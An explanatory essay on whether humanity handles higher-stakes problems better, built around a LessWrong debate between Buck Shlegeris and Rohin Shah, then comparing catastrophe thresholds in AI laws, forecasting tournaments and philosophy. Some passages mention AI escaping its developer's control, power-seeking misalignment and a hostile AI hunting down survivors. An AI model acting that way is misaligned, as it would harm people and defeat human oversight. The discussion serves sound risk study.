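# What counts as a "very bad" outcome, and whether humanity handles higher-stakes problems better

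## The claim and the exchange it comes from

Estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more. Some of the gap comes from technical questions, such as how a virus spreads or how an AI system learns, and some comes from disagreement about whether people behave more sensibly when a great deal is at stake. The *higher-stakes claim* is that humanity handles a problem better the more harm the problem could do. Someone who accepts it can acknowledge a botched vaccination campaign or a ruined fishery and still expect governments to take proper care with a technology that could kill everyone.

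*Stakes* here means the harm that would follow if people handled a problem badly, regardless of how likely that harm is. A large asteroid strike has enormous stakes even in a century when no asteroid is due. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious global harm from which recovery may be possible. Writers set different numerical thresholds.

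The claim in this form comes from an argument about AI on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about existential risk write. In July 2020, Buck Shlegeris posted *How good is humanity at coordination?*, which describes a disagreement he kept having with colleagues. Coordination here means getting many people or states to act together when acting separately would lead to a worse outcome. Rohin Shah, who now heads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of advanced AI, argued the other side in the comments.

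### Two readings of nuclear history

Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had noticed that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) react to the history of nuclear weapons in one of two ways. The pessimists, including Shlegeris, see many near misses and people doing "clearly terrible and risky things", such as building the dead hand, a Soviet system meant to launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the leadership. They conclude that humans probably cannot handle extremely dangerous technology. The optimists point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that none has gone off by accident. They see this as the best possible outcome and take it as evidence that humanity is good at handling such technology.

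Most of the post is a dialogue between Shlegeris and an imagined optimist, who largely agree about what happened but disagree about which evidence matters. The optimist distrusts stories of recklessness, including those in *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's book on American nuclear war planning, because someone will always call a situation a disaster. The optimist would rather count weapons fired and people killed. Shlegeris thinks conduct matters too, since people who took wild risks and got away with it may take them again. They also argue about which of them would have won more bets made in 1945, and so about how much anyone can learn from a disaster that did not occur. In a later comment, David Manheim objected that the conduct was better than Shlegeris allowed, since states signed arms-control treaties, set up inspections and in several cases gave up their weapons.

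Shlegeris raised this because the two camps also gave very different estimates of the existential risk from AI. Optimists about nuclear history tended to put it at 1 to 10%, and pessimists at 40 to 80%. He thought the camps were about equally common among people who work on preventing existential risks, and he admitted that the optimists had lately argued for their figures much more thoroughly. He based these claims on his impressions of the people around him, not on a survey. Public estimates still vary widely. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported about 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction. Hinton added that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

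### Climate change, bioweapons and Covid

The claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better comes up in the dialogue as a defence. The optimist says that coordination failures have never really led to anything very bad. Shlegeris is astonished, and offers climate change, state bioweapons programmes and the response to Covid as counterexamples.

The optimist replies that climate change will leave the world only a few percent worse off. Shlegeris accepts the estimate (at least one commenter did not) but still thinks the example counts, because politicians do not know that the damage will be so limited and are doing much less than would be optimal even for a problem of that size. His point about what politicians know deserves more attention than it got, because stakes can affect people's behaviour only through what they believe the stakes to be. If leaders think that climate change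 threatens civilisation and still do too little, the case counts against the claim even if the actual damage is small.

The optimist then says, "I think we'd do better on problems with actual big stakes." Shlegeris answers, "I don't see any reason to believe that this is true." His evidence is that humanity does not seem to have managed nuclear weapons noticeably better than it manages lesser coordination problems. This returns them to their original disagreement, because an optimist about nuclear history thinks humanity did manage nuclear weapons better. Neither can use the nuclear case to settle the claim without first persuading the other to interpret that history the same way.

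The exchange about bioweapons is similar. The optimist counts state bioweapons programmes among the things that have not led to anything very bad. Shlegeris says that accidental releases from such programmes have already killed thousands of people, that international regulation failed to prevent this, and that he knows of no particular reason why a release could not do worse. He asks what the optimist would think if Covid turned out to have escaped from a bioweapons laboratory. The optimist would change his mind to some degree, and Shlegeris cannot see why, since everyone already knows about the other releases. He marks the optimist's reply to this as "inaudible" because he did not know how to rephrase what people say to him at this point.

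In a comment under the post, Shah said he thought that something, perhaps something nobody has identified, had kept failures from becoming really bad, and that a pandemic from a laboratory would show this barrier to be weaker than he had supposed. He also cited a survey that asked experts how Covid had changed the risk from biological threats. He found their answers a bit more pessimistic than his own view would predict, but more optimistic than he would expect if Shlegeris were right.

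### What Shah meant by "very bad"

Another commenter, ChristianKl, objected that bioweapons programmes had led to something bad, citing the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which seemed to have drawn on American stockpiles. Those attacks killed five people. Shah replied that by "very bad" he meant that "a significant fraction of humanity died, or something comparable to that". He explained that the conversation was about existential risk and that the key claim was something like "humanity does better at higher-stakes problems".

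Shlegeris and Shah were debating how likely humanity is to fail so badly with AI that it does not recover, and the definition follows from that question. A failure that kills five people is evidence about this only if such failures resemble ones that kill billions, and under the higher-stakes claim, they do not. "Or something comparable" covers outcomes in which most people live but humanity loses its future in some other way. "A significant fraction" has no number attached, although elsewhere in the thread Shah remarked that no human-made danger had yet killed 10% of humanity. The amount of harm above which an outcome counts as a catastrophe is a *catastrophe threshold*.

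Shah then narrowed the claim, applying it "mainly to accidents and not to conflict". An accident, in this sense, is harm that nobody involved wanted, and a conflict is harm that some party chose to inflict or risk. He had in mind the Second World War, which humanity did not prevent. By his figure it killed about 2% of all people, and he called it the strongest example against the optimists. He drew the distinction because, "to a first approximation", everyone has an interest in preventing accidents, while some people may have an interest in a conflict. Nobody gains from a reactor meltdown, for example, but a government that starts a war expects to gain something. If the possible gain grows along with the danger, higher stakes could make that government fight harder.

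The exception narrows the claim considerably, and it is hard to apply in the cases that matter most. Donald Hobson, another commenter, described the aim of both sides in the Cold War as deterrence. Neither wanted to launch, but each wanted to look as if it were on a hair trigger. If a false alarm had then set off a nuclear exchange, it would have been an accident, because nobody wanted it, but the missiles were ready to launch only because of the conflict. The escape of a germ from a weapons laboratory would also be an accident that arose from conflict. AI developers may be in this position too, if fear of a rival leads them to accept a chance of disaster that none of them would accept otherwise. Shah concedes with the phrase "first approximation" that interests do not line up perfectly even for accidents, and much of the dispute about AI concerns how far they diverge.

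### What hangs on the claim

A commenter called Vaniver put the disagreement in terms of "whether scope matters". On Vaniver's reading, Shlegeris sees humanity as something like a toddler, who doesn't know what to avoid and can't be more careful around worse hazards, so how badly it gets hurt depends on how dangerous the room is. The optimist sees humanity as an adult with many small fires to deal with, who lets some burn because putting them out isn't worth the effort. Both views are consistent with a world full of minor failures, and they lead to different expectations only about large problems.

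If the claim is true, poor handling of small problems is weak evidence about large ones, since people may have found the small ones not worth the trouble. Good handling of small problems would still be informative, because a society that takes care with a few hundred lives should take at least as much care with a billion, provided the larger problem is no harder to solve. In the discussion of Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), one commenter wrote that if humans were much worse at coordination, we would expect to see, among other things, a nuclear war some time after 1945 and many more plane crashes. An optimist who accepts the higher-stakes claim can count safe aircraft as evidence for optimism and give little weight to a badly handled pandemic. This way of weighing evidence favors the optimist, so using it requires independent grounds for the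 claim.

If the claim is false, the small failures are a fair sample of how humanity behaves. They also make up the vast majority of the record, because problems that could kill a significant fraction of humanity are few and recent.

Shah estimated the risk from AI at about 10%. He would perhaps raise that to 30% if he agreed with the pessimists that this kind of coordination is hard, that humanity has basically never managed it, and that the lack of accidents so far is luck. A different view of humanity's competence could therefore triple his estimate, but it would still be below the range that Shlegeris gave for the pessimists. The remaining difference must come from other beliefs, for instance about how hard it is to make AI safe.

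He also warned against changing an estimate too much because of a single story of incompetence. His illustration started with a 0.1% chance that an accident with some particular powerful technology causes human extinction. Raising that to 10% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by roughly a hundred. Reaching 50% requires a factor of a thousand, and reaching 90% a factor of nearly ten thousand. The optimist's 10% therefore already reflects a lot of bad news about the technology and about how people will respond to it. Shah wrote that when someone offered him one more example of things going wrong, he was tempted to ask where they thought the 10% came from.

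How much Covid can teach us about something a hundred times worse also depends on the higher-stakes claim. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), another LessWrong post, treated the pandemic as a rehearsal for existential risks. In February 2020 its author had cited a forecast that gave the virus a 19% chance of spreading to billions of people, thought that such a spread would probably kill tens of millions, and called it "not even a catastrophic risk". The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, whom the lockdowns gave hope that "when the stakes are high we can take decisive action". It also quotes an opposing line, that brains "don't suddenly supercharge when the stakes go up". The post concludes that planning was as poor as the pessimists had expected, but that the late reaction was much stronger than they had expected.

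Shah has remained fairly optimistic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals disastrously different from those people intended) plausible but did not expect it by default, partly because many of the difficulties should show up early enough for people to work on them. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah expects safety research largely to keep pace if AI begins to speed up its own development, but expects governance to fall behind. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned the common assumption that people cannot coordinate to limit the risk from AI.

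### How the threshold selects the evidence

The argument depends heavily on the choice of threshold. If the threshold is a significant fraction of humanity, every failure that Shlegeris mentioned falls below it. Covid killed less than one person in a hundred, climate change on the optimist's estimate makes the world a few percent worse, and the known bioweapons releases killed thousands. The Second World War comes closest, but Shah sets it aside as a conflict. The remaining record of accidents includes no very bad ones. If the threshold were a few million deaths, Covid would count as a catastrophe that humanity failed to prevent.

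A high threshold for "very bad" also leaves less evidence for the claim. Showing that people do better when more is at stake requires problems that could have reached the threshold but did not, and for most candidates it is disputed whether they could have. Shlegeris saw no reason why a bioweapons accident could not have been far worse than any so far, while Shah suspected that there was a reason. If Shah is right, bioweapons programmes were less dangerous than they looked, and their record is poor evidence that people take more care when the danger is great.

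Both sides risk judging a problem's stakes by its death toll. The toll depends partly on how well people handled the problem, so a grave problem handled well can look minor afterwards, and a lesser one handled badly can look grave. Sorting cases this way will make humanity seem to do worse at higher-stakes problems even if it doesn't. A fair test has to rank problems by the harm people could have foreseen at the time, and then compare what they did about them.

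## Where the line for catastrophe is drawn, in deaths

People who accept Shah's threshold of a "significant fraction of humanity" can still disagree about whether the Black Death would qualify. Legislators, academics and forecasters have had to be more specific. The lowest threshold in current use is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and the highest is fewer than 5,000 people left alive in the world. Two people who each put the risk of "catastrophe" at 10% may therefore have very different death tolls in mind.

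### Laws that start at fifty casualties

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

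The definition determines what companies must plan for and report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious incidents. A low death threshold suits this purpose, because reporting that began only after a million deaths would come too late. The exact number was open to negotiation, and in an earlier draft it was more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

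New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's amended text, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same limits of fifty people and one billion dollars. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two states use the same definition. New York's text also specifies that a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

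Neither definition sets a time period, because each refers to a single incident. Both exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, however many people it might kill. That makes sense for a rule about companies' duties but would be odd in a general definition of catastrophe. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed or sickened 22 people, would not have met even this casualty threshold. A tenth of humanity is now about 820 million people, roughly 16 million times the number the statutes require. A politician who says AI poses a catastrophic risk may mean something like a bad industrial accident, or something ten times as deadly as the Second World War.

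### Ten million deaths

In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a collection of essays that treated asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers as a single field. They wanted people to compare these risks because attention and money are scarce. The Future of Humanity Institute's website for the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives an example on each side of the line for a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if some region escaped entirely, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not.

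This leaves undecided whether an event that kills between 10,000 and 10 million people is a global catastrophe. The editors saw no need for a precise cut-off, and they were probably right for the purpose of marking out a field of study. They also gave no time limit. Ten million people were about 0.15% of the world's population in 2008, so an event could easily qualify as a global catastrophe without threatening civilisation. By this definition, humanity has failed to prevent several global catastrophes in little more than a century, including both world wars.

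### A tenth, a quarter and nearly everyone

Writers mainly worried about humanity's survival tend to draw the line at the death of a tenth of the world's population. The definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events or processes that would kill approximately a tenth of humanity "or have a comparable impact". That last phrase is very close to Shah's "or something comparable" and has the same weakness, because somebody still has to decide what is comparable.

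The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting exercise held in 2022. Its organisers needed a question with a definite answer, so they defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and did not count comparable harms.

Climate researchers needed a definition because many papers and speeches had called climate change catastrophic without saying what that meant. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a research programme on the worst outcomes and set two thresholds. A "global decimation risk" is the probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, and a "global catastrophic risk" is the probability of losing 25%. Both also require severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, and the loss can take years or decades. The 25% figure goes back at least to 1999, when the writer Austen Atkinson used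 it.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are partly arbitrary and intend them as rough guides. They chose 10% to mark a loss with a precedent and 25% to mark one without. The distinction is useful for testing whether humanity handles higher-stakes problems better, because if only unprecedented losses count as failures, the record can't contain any.

The tournament's organisers counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Even that threshold is very hard to reach. Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* that people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably any nuclear winter that followed.

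### What a death count has to settle

The line for catastrophe can be an absolute number of deaths or a share of the population. An absolute line, such as 10 million deaths, becomes easier to cross as the population grows. Ten million people were over 2% of humanity in 1340 and are about 0.12% now. A share tracks the chance that the survivors can rebuild, which is what matters to someone worried about existential risk. But it makes the same number of deaths count for less when the population is larger, and people who care about the victims for their own sake have no reason to accept that.

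The time window matters because about 60 million people die each year anyway. Even without a catastrophe, nearly 4% of humanity dies in any five years and more than 20% in any thirty, so a definition has to count only deaths beyond those that would have occurred otherwise. A 10% toll within five years would be unmistakable. Over several decades, the count depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the disaster, which is easy to dispute. But a long window also includes slow disasters, which could include a famine caused by decades of warming. These give people the most time to respond, so a short window excludes problems that humanity might be expected to handle relatively well.

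Kemp and colleagues write of a "loss" of population, which is also ambiguous because it could mean deaths or a net decline. More people were alive in 1950 than in 1940 despite the Second World War, because births outnumbered deaths, so the decade shows no net loss. The tournament avoided this ambiguity by counting deaths for catastrophe and survivors for extinction.

Indirect deaths often outnumber direct ones. The Future of Humanity Institute noted that for many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from effects on social order. A nuclear war could kill more people through hunger than through explosions. Kemp and colleagues are concerned with climate change partly because it could help bring about wars, epidemics and food crises. Deaths from heat and storms alone would probably never reach 10%. The California and New York statutes address indirect causation with the phrase "materially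 contribute", which covers deaths caused partly by a model and partly by the person who used it.

A death threshold also requires deciding which events to count together. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, and so passes 10 million deaths in less than a year and a half, but it is rarely listed as a global catastrophe. The review *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* explains the convention that many small independent events do not add up to an existential catastrophe, which takes one decisive event, several at once, or a single chain of them. Some disasters are hard to separate in this way. Troop movements in the First World War helped to spread the influenza of 1918, and a historian could reasonably count the war and the pandemic together or separately.

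### Five historical disasters

The table below compares five of the deadliest events on record with the main lines for catastrophe. The shares of world population killed are rough, and for the medieval events they depend as much on guesses about world population as on guesses about the death toll. The US Census Bureau's compilation of historical estimates gives a world population of 360 to 450 million in 1200, about 443 million in 1340 and 350 to 374 million in 1400.

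| Event | Deaths, in millions | Share of humanity | Over 10 million dead | Over 10% within five years | At least 10% over decades | At least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 25–90 | 6–20% | Yes | Possibly | Probably | No |
| Mongol conquests, 13th century | 20–60 | 4–17% | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 | 1–6% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second World War | 50–85 | 2–4% | Yes | No | No | No |
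| Covid, from 2020 | 7–27 | 0.1–0.3% | Yes, on excess deaths | No | No | No |

The low estimate of deaths from the Black Death is a third of Europe's population, with no deaths elsewhere included. The high estimate is the entire fall in world population between 1340 and 1400, which includes deaths from later plague outbreaks and the wars that ended Mongol rule in China. A common middle estimate is 10% of the world's population, which would require many deaths outside Europe, where records are poor. Astral Codex Ten gives about 20% each for the plague and the Mongols, at or above the top of the range for each. It doubts that either would meet the tournament's definition, because the deaths took decades. This is true of the Mongols, but the first wave of plague crossed most of Europe and the Middle East between 1347 and 1351, so it mostly fits the five-year window. Whether it qualifies depends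 mainly on how many people died in Asia.

Estimates of deaths in the Mongol conquests rely heavily on Chinese tax registers. The registered population fell enormously, but some of the missing people had fled or belonged to households that officials no longer counted. If the higher estimates are right, the conquests killed at least 10% of humanity, and Shah was wrong to say that no human-made danger has yet done so, unless he meant a danger that acts quickly. He might also exclude the conquests as a conflict, as he did the Second World War.

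His figure of about 2% for that war is at the bottom of the range of estimates. The world had roughly 2.3 billion people in 1940, so 2% would be 46 million deaths. Most recent totals run from 70 to 85 million, or between 3 and 4%, and the higher ones include deaths from famine and disease in places such as China and Bengal. Correcting the figure somewhat strengthens the best example against the optimists, but the war still killed well under a tenth of humanity.

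Whether Covid crosses the 2008 line for deaths depends on the method of counting. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths, which is below the line. But the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, and the estimate from *The Economist*'s model later passed 25 million. The pandemic also meets the economic test, since the International Monetary Fund put the lost output at over $12 trillion.

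None of the five reached 25%. If the line is 10%, there is one probable case in history and one possible one. Both happened more than 600 years ago, when nobody had the means to prevent them on a global scale, so they are very weak evidence of how a modern government would handle a danger of that size.

### How far forecasts move with the line

In the 2022 tournament, the same participants answered for two lines, so comparing their answers shows how much the choice of line changes people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the tournament from June to October with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other relevant subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people who had predicted events up to two years ahead with unusual accuracy.

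The participants worked in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and had to write out their reasons. Forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for having been right about extinction, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. They also offered prizes for persuasive arguments. Very few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

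The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Moving the line from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone cut the experts' estimate by a factor of about three and the superforecasters' by a factor of nine. It also widened the disagreement between the groups, with the experts' estimate going from about twice the superforecasters' to six times.

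Rose Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute, reports that the AI experts gave a median 12% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups thought the danger before 2030 was small. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.35%, and the superforecasters at 0.01%.

The choice of line can change which danger ranks first, and therefore how someone would prioritise spending on prevention. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. For extinction they gave nuclear weapons 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. For pathogens, covered in a separate survey, the estimate falls from 1.8% for catastrophe to 0.012% for extinction, a factor of 150. The gap between catastrophe and extinction is probably wider for nuclear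 weapons and pathogens than for AI because wars and epidemics leave survivors in remote places, whereas a hostile AI might look for them. Some participants doubted that it would, because an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing people who live so far away.

Almost any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so extinction has to be less likely than catastrophe even if people take no more care to avoid it. The lower figures for extinction therefore don't support the higher-stakes claim. The teams' written reasons are more relevant. Some participants argued that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems because people would see the danger, which is the higher-stakes claim applied to AI. Others replied that people would do it anyway because the systems would be so efficient, or that investment in safety would be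 too low because each party would leave the others to pay for it.

The estimates need some caution. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers instead asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, but nobody had tested them. If the effect on them were even a hundredth as large, it would be larger than the effect of moving the line for catastrophe. The experts were also an unusual group, as 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

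Comparisons with other forecasts often go wrong because the forecasts use different thresholds. Astral Codex Ten compares the superforecasters' 1% with Toby Ord's estimate of about 16% as if both were chances of extinction, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader, and it runs to 2120. Hadshar lists several other estimates for AI. Joe Carlsmith gave roughly 14% for AI systems seeking power in unintended ways and doing more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and 5% for an existential catastrophe. An earlier survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom found 5% both for AI killing a billion people and for extinction, so the respondents evidently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

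The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for a question much like the tournament's catastrophe question rose from 30% in summer 2022 to 38% a year later, and the part due to AI rose from 6% to 15%. Metaculus attracts many people who already worry about these risks, which may explain why its estimate started so much higher than the tournament's. The institute asked a few of its participants again in May 2023, and most of them had not changed their forecasts.

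The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. It finds that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less weight than their reputation suggests, although across all 38 questions the more accurate participants did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk.

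A later study by the same institute drew the line differently. Its 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject. The institute's research director said in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The researchers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included a fall of at least 50% in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group put the chance of these at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

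Karger thinks this means the two groups disagree mostly about timing. That may well be right, but the researchers changed both the time period and the line for catastrophe, so we can't tell from the answers how much each change contributed to the convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists several other sources of disagreement. One is whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which affects the extinction figure far more than a figure for half the population. Another is how well participants expected society to respond to the danger.

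## What a death count leaves out

A definition based on deaths would count a plague that killed a quarter of humanity as a catastrophe, even if the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within a few centuries. It would miss a permanent worldwide tyranny that killed few people. Philosophers who work on existential risk mostly use the loss of humanity's future as the threshold instead, and Shah's phrase "or something comparable" could include such a loss.

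### Definitions by lost future

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It calls a danger endurable if people could recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill or irreversibly cripple them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years are both endurable.

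*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the wording to "potential for desirable future development" and listed four ways of losing it. Humanity could die out early or stagnate forever. It could also reach technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature) in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction, collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia.

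Human extinction alone is too simple a test of catastrophe, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* might also give way to successors that are just as intelligent and sentient, which need not be bad. With both corrections, the test becomes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

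That still leaves out outcomes that could be about as bad, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level forever, or climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. It also relies on extinction being a great loss. Some people deny this, because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness or because of what humans do to animals. Greaves points out that even they probably want a term that covers a permanent tyranny.

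### What expected value costs in clarity

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Expected value is the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. She measures the fraction against what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly. Leaving permanence aside, if V is the value of the future, C is the event and X is that immediate extinction, then C is an existential catastrophe when

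E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here α is the large fraction, and she considers both 50% and 90% reasonable.

Suppose the future is worth 100 units more than extinction. A regime then takes over and makes life worth no more than extinction would be, but there is a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it and restore everything. Expected value falls from 100 to 1, so the takeover counts at either fraction. Greaves uses a case like this to argue against defining humanity's "potential" as the best future still open to it. Under that definition, the 1% chance leaves humanity's potential intact, so no catastrophe has occurred. A sensible definition has to consider how probable the good futures are, and she argues that potential then amounts to expected value.

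Her definition handles such cases well, but applying it requires several choices, including whose probabilities to use. Greaves imagines dictators who have used AI to make their rule permanent. Only their inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow them. When people discover the truth, they expect a much worse future, so a definition that counted any such drop in expected value would make the discovery itself a catastrophe. She avoids this by counting only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Whether something is a catastrophe still depends on the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. Using actual value instead of expected value would remove that dependence, but then nobody living under the regime could be sure that a catastrophe had happened, since the regime might still fall.

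Shah ran into a similar difficulty when a commenter asked him how likely AI was to ruin the future without killing everyone, for instance by locking in people's present values. He mostly declined to answer. Setting aside AI systems that work against people, he could imagine saying more than 90% if people's "actual" values are defined as exactly what they would settle on after one specific kind of reflection, and about 0% under other definitions. Knowing more about AI would not narrow that range much, because it comes from the different definitions of "values".

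Expected value also depends on how well people will handle whatever happens next. Ord considered measuring potential by what humanity would achieve if it followed the best possible course. Greaves rejects this measure, since many of the futures people fear are bad precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. Anyone who applies her definition must therefore already have a view of humanity's competence, which is what Shah and Shlegeris disagree about. An optimist will expect the survivors of a war to rebuild sensibly, and so will classify fewer wars as existential catastrophes.

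### The last one per cent

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for looking beyond the death toll. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

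His reason was the length of the future. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, its history so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness. Bostrom later calculated that if a billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people alive now. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would object because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. People can therefore accept Parfit's conclusion without adding up future lives,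 but it still depends on the future being worth having.

If a catastrophe is defined as the death of at least a tenth or a quarter of humanity, both wars qualify, and killing the last 1% makes no difference. This looks like a serious fault in a definition meant for existential risk, but only if the survivors of the first war would go on to enjoy most of the remaining billion years. If they never recover, the two wars are almost equally bad.

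### Whether survivors would rebuild

One per cent of humanity is now about 82 million people, roughly the world's population 2,500 to 3,000 years ago. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors would not rebuild. Unlike their ancestors, survivors would have much of what people have learned in books and much refined metal in the ruins. Humanity has recovered fairly quickly from smaller losses. For example, world population was back to about its level before the Black Death by 1500. However, that plague killed at most about a fifth of humanity and left farms, mines and governments in place, so it is weak evidence about recovery from a loss of 99%.

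The main argument against recovery, which Bostrom suggested in his earlier paper, is that industrial societies may have used up too many of the easily available resources, such as coal, that a primitive society would need to reach our level again. He was also unsure whether a human population living in stone-age conditions would be any harder to wipe out than another animal species. Survivors might also rebuild and then destroy themselves again with the same weapons. Bostrom considers an endless cycle of this kind possible but hard to sustain, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time without ever killing everyone.

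Nobody has good evidence about how likely recovery is. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) concludes that researchers cannot credibly distinguish disasters that would end humanity's prospects from those that would not. Economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead, and historians have not settled whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's long-run path.

This uncertainty gives people who care mainly about the distant future a reason to pay attention to the lower threshold. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% and the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies at 9%, which leaves roughly eight percentage points for disasters with survivors. If one in eight of those disasters made recovery impossible, they would contribute as much existential risk as extinction does. Someone who thinks the fraction is one in a thousand can ignore them,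 but would need an argument for being so confident.

### Losing the future without mass death

People were comparing lost freedom with mass death long before they worried about AI. During the Cold War, they argued over whether it was better to be "red than dead", that is, to live under communist rule than to die in a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) thought this comparison too narrow, mainly because it ignored what a nuclear war would do to future generations. By the same reasoning, a permanent tyranny is far worse than a temporary one, because it harms every later generation as well as the people alive when it begins.

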